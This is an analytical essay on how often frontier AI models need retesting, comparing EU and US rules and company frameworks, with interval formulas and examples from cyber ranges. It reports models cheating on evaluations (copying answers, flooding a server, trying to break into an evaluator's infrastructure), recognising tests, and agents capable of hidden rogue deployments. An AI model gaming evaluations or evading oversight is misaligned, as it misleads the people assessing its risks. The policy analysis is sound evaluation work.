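### Changes around the model

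New tools can make a model much more dangerous without any retraining. A model that can only write text can describe an attack on a network, but with a command line and internet access it may be able to carry one out. Customers notice when a developer launches such a tool, but not when the developer privately grants extra permissions to one large client. The developer, in turn, may not see the tools that clients build for themselves.

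A developer could argue that a new tool is a separate product and that the model hasn't changed. This argument could succeed under a state law that refers to a modified "version" of a model. It's much less likely to succeed under the EU Code, which lists "access to additional tools" among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. The Code also lists material changes in how people use the model or in the systems they build it into.

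Wider access increases the number of people who might misuse a model and the number of attempts they can make at breaking its safeguards, even though the model's capabilities stay the same. An evaluation that was good enough for 50 vetted partners may be inadequate for the general public. The developer knows exactly who has access, and outsiders can see the main steps, such as a move from a private trial to open sign-up. But the number of users is a crude measure, since one skilled group of attackers can matter more than a million students. A developer can also easily game it by letting people in gradually, so that no single day looks like an expansion.

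Releasing the weights is the most extreme form of wider access, because the developer can't take them back and users can train the safeguards away. This makes it an unusually good trigger for a new evaluation, and it is also public and happens on a particular day. The evaluation has to come before the release to be of much use.

A model's last evaluation can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. For example, a researcher may find that an old model solves far more hacking tasks when several copies check each other's work, so the last evaluation now understates what the model can do. Rules that require a new evaluation only when a model is modified do not cover such improvements in elicitation. Outside evaluators often notice them before the developer does, and attackers may know about them before either.

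Developers who sign the EU Code must update their assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give the example of a development that materially improves the best available evaluation methods. This trigger is weak because a developer can decide that a new method makes no material difference, and it has little reason to look for one. Acting on the trigger can also be expensive, since a good new method casts doubt on the evaluations of every comparable model at once.

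An incident is the most persuasive trigger for a new evaluation, but it comes late. If a model has helped someone break into a hospital network, the earlier assessment was probably wrong about something. Victims and journalists can observe some incidents, while others appear only in the developer's logs. Many incidents cannot be traced to a model. Someone who got useful advice on a pathogen might not act on it for a year, and investigators might never learn where the advice came from. A developer that keeps fewer logs will find fewer incidents, and it can classify the ones it finds as minor.

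The Code covers near misses as well as serious incidents, including those that involve "a similar model". When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, other signatories with comparable models arguably had grounds to review their own assessments. The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents within deadlines and to describe in their frameworks how they respond, but don't specifically require a new evaluation afterwards.

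### Fixed dates

The main advantage of fixed dates is that anyone can check whether a report is late. Regular testing also catches slow changes that no single event would reveal. But it misses whatever happens between tests, and it can waste testers' time on models that haven't changed. A developer can also meet a deadline with a superficial test, or make a big change the day after.

Under the EU Code, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. The update rests on a full risk assessment, although the developer can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. There are three exceptions:

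- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its tools and settings let it do) haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk that the developer has identified.

The exception for unchanged models seems a sensible way to save effort, but it removes part of the value of having a date. An unchanged model may have become more dangerous because attackers have learned to use it better, and the developer would then need to notice this and rely on the event triggers. The problem with the exception for a coming release is that launches slip. The old model may also stay in use long after its successor arrives, and once it is no longer among the developer's most capable models, the six-month rule doesn't apply to it.

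To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to come about, and know of no difference that would materially increase it. The reference model must itself have gone through the full process, unless it was already on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. If the reference model no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. These conditions are fairly strict, but the developer applies them itself.

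The Code also requires developers to assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to review its framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Reviewing a framework is different from retesting a model, and a developer could meet these state requirements without running any new tests.

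The interval is shorter for models in internal use. In all three states, large developers must send the authorities a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's office has to agree to a different schedule, while California only requires the developer to communicate it in writing. The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that made no assessment that quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise.

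### The companies' own intervals

The three leading American developers have voluntary frameworks that describe how they test for dangerous abilities, and the early versions gave specific numbers for how often to test. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

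The companies have since loosened these schedules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. It wanted to avoid rushed testing, and acknowledged finishing one set of evaluations three days late under the old rule. The February 2026 version of its policy provides for risk reports every three to six months.

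OpenAI's April 2025 version has no compute multiple. It covers each new frontier model, unexpectedly large gains from small updates, and significant changes in deployment that mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples of such changes are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features, nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions also dropped the fixed numbers, and the company now says it will test regularly and set its alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level between tests.

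There were decent technical reasons for this. A multiple of training compute is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting if much of its improvement comes from tools and from thinking longer. But it's much harder for an outsider to catch a company failing to test "regularly" than to catch one missing a three-month deadline, which Anthropic's three-day slip shows was possible.

The table sets out the longest interval that each text allows.

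| Text | Status in December 2026 | What is due | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to a law in force | Updated report on each of the developer's most capable models | Six months, with three exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to a law in force | Assessment of the developer's framework | 12 months |
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework review | One year |
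| California SB 53 | In force | Summary of internal-use assessments | Three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Framework review | One year |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Summary of internal-use assessments | Three months, or a schedule agreed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Framework review and independent audit | One year |
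| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Report by an independent verification organization | Six months |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 version | Company commitment | Risk report | Six months |

The FRONTIER Act would let its verifier report more often than every six months, depending on how serious the risks are and how quickly they change. This is useful because someone other than the developer could shorten the interval, but the report would still be an audit of the company, not a test of its models.

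### One model from January to June

Suppose a large developer releases its best model in January 2027. In February it makes a minor update that improves the model's writing style without changing its test scores. In April it lets the model browse the web and run code, and in June it adds a new safeguard. The developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in California and New York. The table also shows what the two federal bills would require if they were law by then.

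| Step | EU Code | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | American AI Security Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, release | Full assessment before release | Transparency report with assessment summaries | Transparency report | NSA review before release |
| February, minor update | Nothing, or a light test if the developer's framework calls for one | Nothing, unless the developer's own definition covers it | Probably nothing | Nothing, unless the regulations count it as substantial |
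| April, web and code tools | Full assessment before the tools go live, unless the January one covered them | New report if the developer's own definition covers tools | Probably a new report, since a new feature can count | NSA review if the regulations count new tools |
| June, new safeguard | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Depends on the regulations |

The rules differ most at the April step. If a deliberate change undermines the earlier case for the model's safety, the EU Code requires the developer to finish the new assessment before users get the change. In California, the developer could switch on the tools without a new report if its framework defined modification only as retraining.

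The developer might not need a full assessment in Europe either. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, the Code requires evaluators to test a model with the kind of tools its developer is planning or considering for it. If the company already had browsing and code in mind in January, it should have tested the model with them then, and in April it would mostly need to check that the real tools matched the ones in the test. This rewards developers for planning ahead, but it also tempts them to claim that an early prototype was close enough to the real tools.

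The next European report is due in July, unless the developer sent the AI Office an updated report in April, in which case the six months run until October. If the June safeguard is a separate filter, the model itself is unchanged. Extra refusal training, however, changes the model's tendencies, so the developer could no longer rely on the exception for unchanged models, though it might still qualify under "similarly safe or safer". It is harder to say whether a repair like this should itself trigger retesting, because fixing one weakness can create another.

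### Dates, events or both

Event triggers tie testing to changes in risk, and they can require it before a change ships. On a purely six-monthly schedule, the April tools in the example would have run for about three months before anyone had to evaluate them. A developer that knew the test dates could also ship its riskiest change just after each one.

If only events trigger a new evaluation, somebody has to recognise them. The developer usually sees them first, but it also has to pay for the evaluation and perhaps delay a launch. Even a developer acting in good faith can miss an event. A product team that has worked on an update for three weeks will tend to think of it as minor, and nobody in particular is responsible for noticing when a year of minor updates adds up to a major change. A fixed date triggers an evaluation without anyone having to judge whether something important has happened.

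Event-based and scheduled evaluations fail in different ways, so combining them seems clearly better than choosing one. A model would need an evaluation before users got any material change, and another after a set period whether or not it had changed. Only a full evaluation should restart that period, since otherwise a developer could keep postponing the next one with small tests. The length of the period should depend on how fast evaluation results go out of date.

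The EU Code comes closest to this. Besides the full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they define by factors such as time, compute, user access or tools. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment. This limits the burden of frequent testing, which is the best objection to having more triggers. But the developer picks the points and judges the results, and light tests are less likely to catch an ability that requires skilled elicitation.

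New elicitation methods and public incidents are the triggers that outsiders can observe about as well as the developer can, so it would make sense to let a government evaluator start a retest when it sees one. The AI Office already has the power to evaluate models itself in some circumstances. CAISI and AISI could do the same for models they can access, if they had the staff, but they would need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

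## How quickly an evaluation result goes out of date

A test result goes out of date partly because people learn to get better performance from the same model. Newer models also affect how much danger the old one adds and how well defenders can cope with it. Nearly all published figures on the speed of AI progress compare successive models, so they are a poor guide to how fast one released model becomes more dangerous.

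### Better use of the same model

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its initial training, such as connecting it to a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and choosing the best. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such techniques by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a search tool does as well as a model trained with five times as much compute but no search tool, the gain is 5.

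Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. In one surveyed experiment, researchers trained a copy of a model to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the copy picked the one to submit. A model with 6 billion parameters did better this way than an ordinary one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the judge used only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

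Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who cannot afford to train a frontier model can still improve one. Customers of a closed model can change the prompts and build tools around it, while users of an open-weight model can apply all of these techniques.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have reported the benchmarks on which each technique did best. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. The gains probably don't multiply, since Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns from combining techniques on the same task. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so a competent evaluation in 2026 already includes some of the biggest gains on the 2023 list.

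There seems to be no comparable survey of the models of 2025 and 2026, but some recent scores are relevant. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight model V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scores 133. Less than four weeks later DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3's base model further in reasoning, which scores 140. This seven-point gain is more than models without such training usually gained in a year. Anyone with V3's weights, enough chips and a lot of skill could in principle have done the same, so an evaluation of V3 could have been badly out of date within a month.

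Extra computation at the time of use has had a smaller effect on this index. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computation on each question. GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points above GPT-5.5, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The margins of error overlap, so some of the growth in the gap may be noise.

The nonprofit METR, which measures how well AI agents work on their own, has made a more direct comparison. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January, METR (2026) published results for five models on the same tasks under two sets of testing software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes and 6. The differences for the other three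 models were not statistically significant, and on a larger set of tasks o3's two results were nearly identical. So switching between two competent general-purpose set-ups seems to matter little. METR wasn't trying to find the best set-up for each model, though, and an attacker with a particular goal might try to.

Because a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protections start before the model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers were extending the model and stopped risky uses. Nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

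### How newer models change an old result

An old model can become less dangerous without changing. If a better model with equally weak safeguards is on the market, an attacker has little reason to use the old one. Defenders can also use newer models to find and fix the software flaws that the old one could exploit, although a small hospital may take years to install the fixes.

The same progress can weaken an old model's safeguards. Attackers can use a newer model to write jailbreaks for an older one, or to break a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. A favourable safeguard result depends on how good the attackers were as well as on the model, so one from last year is probably less reliable than a capability result of the same age.

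Evaluators who measure uplift also have to decide what to compare the model with. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's safety documentation. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15-day estimate would presumably be lower if people without Mythos could use Opus 5.5. A threshold defined as extra help beyond existing tools therefore moves each time those tools improve, and a model's measured uplift can fall while its abilities stay the same.

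Some conclusions explicitly apply to a short period. In a study of four AI companies, METR found that AI agents inside them could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". The study covered the month to 16 March and came out on 19 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the reassuring finding about large deployments was already two months old when it was published. For this kind of risk, METR considers repeatedly assessing a whole company much more promising than assessing each model once at its public release.

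### How fast the frontier is moving

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training advanced by 6 points a year. The highest score is 174 on the dashboard Globaia, which uses Epoch's data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that record in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month.

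In Epoch's August data, Claude Fable 5 had held the record since its release in June, with a score of 162. A rise to 174 by November is about twice the 14-point pace. But this is only one interval, and the scale itself may have shifted a little, since the original GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's data and 126 in Epoch's August data.

METR's time horizons are easier to use in a calculation because they have a natural unit. Under the method METR introduced in January 2026, the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, and 89 days when counting only models since 2024. Metavert gives an updated post-2023 figure of about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

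A rough cross-check comes from Ramez Naam, a critic of these charts, who writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the five-point rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

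The pace may now be faster. After examining Anthropic's internal data for nearly three months, METR published its findings on 5 November. By October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to dispute once the data include unreleased models. An evaluator who sees only released models may notice a change of pace months late.

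Naam thinks that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that on real tasks inside the companies, models succeed 80% of the time on work that takes a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is a serious objection to using one doubling time for every risk. Hacking resembles the benchmark tasks, since an attempt to break into a computer usually either works or doesn't, and the model can check whether it worked. Running a laboratory is closer to the messy office work in Naam's data, so biological risks that depend on laboratory work may grow more slowly.

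All these rates describe progress across successive models. A single released model's time horizon may stay the same for most of a year and then jump when somebody finds a better way to use the model.

### How long a safety margin lasts

With a doubling time, it's possible to estimate how long a reassuring result lasts. Suppose that the ability of the best models doubles every D months, and that a test put them a factor M below a dangerous threshold. After t months their ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold when this factor equals M, which happens after D × log2(M) months. Evaluators have to start the next test earlier than that, because testing and responding take some time, L. The result is therefore good for:

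D × log2(M) − L months

For example, let D be 4 months, M be 4, and L be 1.5 months. Ability has to double twice to reach the threshold, which takes 8 months, so the next test should start after 6.5 months. These numbers are illustrative, not a recommendation, though 4 months is close to METR's doubling time. An evaluation like METR's takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which leaves about a month of L to act on the result.

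The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table keeps L at 1.5 months.

| Ability doubles every | Threshold is 2 times the measured ability | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 months | 2.5 months | 6.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months | 16.5 months |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the 6.5 months shrink by more than half, to 2.5, because testing and responding take as long as before. The six-month interval in the EU's Code of Practice would suit the middle of the table but be far too long for the top row. With a doubling time of four months, the interval falls to zero if the threshold is less than 1.3 times a model's measured ability. Such a model needs protections immediately, because its successors could cross the threshold before anyone finished the next test and responded.

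M is usually the hardest number to find. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, so at a doubling every four months, the uncertainty in this one test equals about 15 months of progress. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

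Cheating can make it impossible to tell whether there is any margin. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test or broke its rules. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If a government had set a threshold of 160 hours, or four working weeks, and D and L were the same as before, the result would last nearly 14 months at 11 hours and about 3 months at 71 hours. At more than 270 hours, the model would already have crossed the threshold. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

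The formula also assumes smooth growth. When OpenAI's o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored nearly 7 points above the best earlier model on Epoch's index, more than a year's progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models. A testing schedule based on the trend of early 2024 would have been out of date within weeks, which is a good reason to retest after a new training method appears, even if no test is scheduled.

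For a single released model, D would have to be the rate at which people find better ways to use it, and nobody seems to know that rate. Using the industry's rate instead will often lead to more testing than necessary, but as DeepSeek's R1 showed, a month between tests is sometimes too long.

### How often to look for new flaws

Safeguards need a different calculation because they work until someone finds a way around them, rather than drifting steadily towards a threshold. Reliability engineers have a standard formula for similar problems, such as how often to inspect a backup generator that might have failed unnoticed. More frequent inspections cost more but find faults sooner.

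Let c be the cost of one test, λ the number of new serious flaws that appear each year, and h the cost of leaving one flaw undetected for a year. If evaluators test every T years, they spend c/T a year on testing. A flaw appears on average halfway between two tests, so it goes undetected for T/2 years and costs hT/2. With λ flaws a year, the total yearly cost is:

c/T + λhT/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

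T = sqrt(2c / (λh))

If a test costs $1 million, two new serious flaws appear each year, and each flaw costs $10 million for every year it stays undetected, then T is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32 years (just under four months). At that interval, testing and undetected flaws each cost about $3.2 million a year. Testing once a year would raise the total from $6.3 million to $11 million, and testing every month would raise it to nearly $13 million. These numbers are also only illustrative, since no developer or government has published reliable values for all three inputs.

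Because of the square root, moderate errors in the inputs have a limited effect on the best interval. If there were eight new flaws a year instead of two, it would fall by half, to about two months. A bigger problem is that the obvious way to estimate λ is from the number of flaws that earlier tests found. An evaluator who tests rarely or badly will find few flaws, estimate a low λ, and conclude that even less testing is needed. New flaws also don't appear at a steady rate, since one new jailbreak technique can make several models vulnerable on the same day.

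The basic formula also assumes that every test finds every flaw and that someone fixes it immediately. If a test has only a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw stays undetected for an average of 1.5T instead of 0.5T, and the best interval in the example drops to a little over two months. This calculation is still optimistic because it treats each test as an independent chance to find the flaw. Repeating the same attacks every two months will keep missing the same flaw, so it would be better to spend part of the money on different testers or methods.

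The formula is least useful for the catastrophic risks that governments worry about most. If an undetected flaw cost $10 billion a year instead of $10 million, the best interval would be under four days, less than METR needs for one evaluation. Nobody can put a credible price on a small chance of a pandemic. Minimising average cost also makes sense only for an organisation that can absorb a bad year, not for a loss that can't be reversed. For such flaws, limiting who can use the model and monitoring it continuously would do more good than choosing a better date for the next test.

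## Keeping the tests themselves current

Scheduling another test is only useful if the test can still distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Tests can lose this ability within a year because models reach the top score, are trained on the answers, find shortcuts, or recognise that they are being tested. The threat can also change, so that a test that is still accurate measures something that no longer matters much.

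### Running out of room at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure much further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports three cases, with the model scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level maths problems), 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench.

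The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert questions from many disciplines, to resist this. The best model scored about 8% in the January 2025 paper that introduced the test (Phan et al.). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the official answers are wrong, so the remaining gap overstates how much models can still improve. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

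The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Refining the questions should make scores easier to trust, but future models can improve on that score by at most 32 percentage points.

A test stays useful longer if it includes tasks that no current model can do. The security company Irregular sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber test into levels from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the test can still measure improvement in stronger models. The levels may not rank difficulty quite correctly, though, since both models did better on the Hard challenges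 than on the Medium ones.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test and its solutions can end up in the training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, partly because frontier models could reproduce reference fixes from memory.

New questions avoid this problem for a while. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A lower score on newer vulnerabilities could mean that they are harder or that the model read about the old ones in training, and the two scores alone can't show which.

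A model can also find the answers during the test. CAISI searched its old test logs for this and published the results in late 2025. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it gets the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the intended task.

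CAISI gives examples of both. OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the web for write-ups of old hacking competitions and copied out the secret strings that counted as answers. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would hang a server, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. On the two other benchmarks, the rate for each type of cheating was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Even a few false successes can matter when two models' scores are close or when a single success would cross a threshold.

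AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counted all attempts to cheat, not just successful ones. All five models it tested tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. In one case AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was little help.

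Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts. AISI does this by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and believes those results contain no successful cheating. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known cheating methods for each benchmark and had people check the successful cases, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Evaluators can also look for loopholes before any model takes the test. R&D World reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, has built BenchJack, a scanner that checks how easily an agent could hack a benchmark.

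### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, or hide what it can do. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" during one of Anthropic's evaluations. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

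The experiment shows that test environments leak information, though not that the agent went on to hide anything. Evaluators therefore have to update a test's environment as well as its questions, because usernames, file paths and implausible company data can all reveal that a model is being tested. Old tests are especially easy to recognise if descriptions of them are in the training data.

### Changing threats

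Early cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker finds a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own simulated networks because the puzzles were too simple, were unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring real defenders use.

Biology tests have to change too. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information in published papers, an ability that a quiz about pathogens would not measure. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it used to.

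Tests of safeguards go out of date as attackers invent new jailbreaks. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and adds new rounds of automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The old jailbreaks show whether earlier repairs still hold, but a developer can train its model to resist them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a rise is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

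### How models overtook AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model tries to break into. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

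Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by mid-May, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but a model had now completed both ranges.

AISI had already warned in April that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it planned harder ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include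 signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted way in. The model starts with network access but no login details and has to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research section. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

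AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved Zero Energy the first time it used the test (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

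Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes test conditions that helped the models considerably. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders were responding to attacks. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.

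The most important problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI acknowledged that the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Because of this error, the result doesn't show that either model could have broken into Zero Energy from outside, but it is still good evidence of a large jump in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and never succeeded. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.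 But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Scores on the Zero Energy range rose from zero to perfect between one generation of models and the next. Its success rate can't be used to rank models stronger than GPT-6 Astra, although time and cost still can. AISI plans to improve the network's isolation and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. Adding live defenders would probably make a bigger difference. AISI said in April that it intended to add real-time incident response to its ranges, but Zero Energy didn't have it.

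### Replacing a test without losing the record

If evaluators replace a test with a harder one and the best score falls from 95% to 40%, models haven't become worse, but it's hard to say how much they have improved. Exam boards face a similar problem whenever they write a new exam, and they often solve it with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions.

A simple way to use anchors is the Rasch model from educational testing. It assumes that the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) equal the test-taker's ability divided by the question's difficulty. Suppose an old AI model got 50% of the anchors right (odds of 1). A new model gets 80% of them right (odds of 4), but only 40% of the new questions (odds of 2/3). The new questions are therefore 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6 times as difficult as the anchors. The old model's odds on them would be 1/6, so evaluators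 can estimate, without running it again, that it would score about 14% on the new questions, compared with the new model's 40%.

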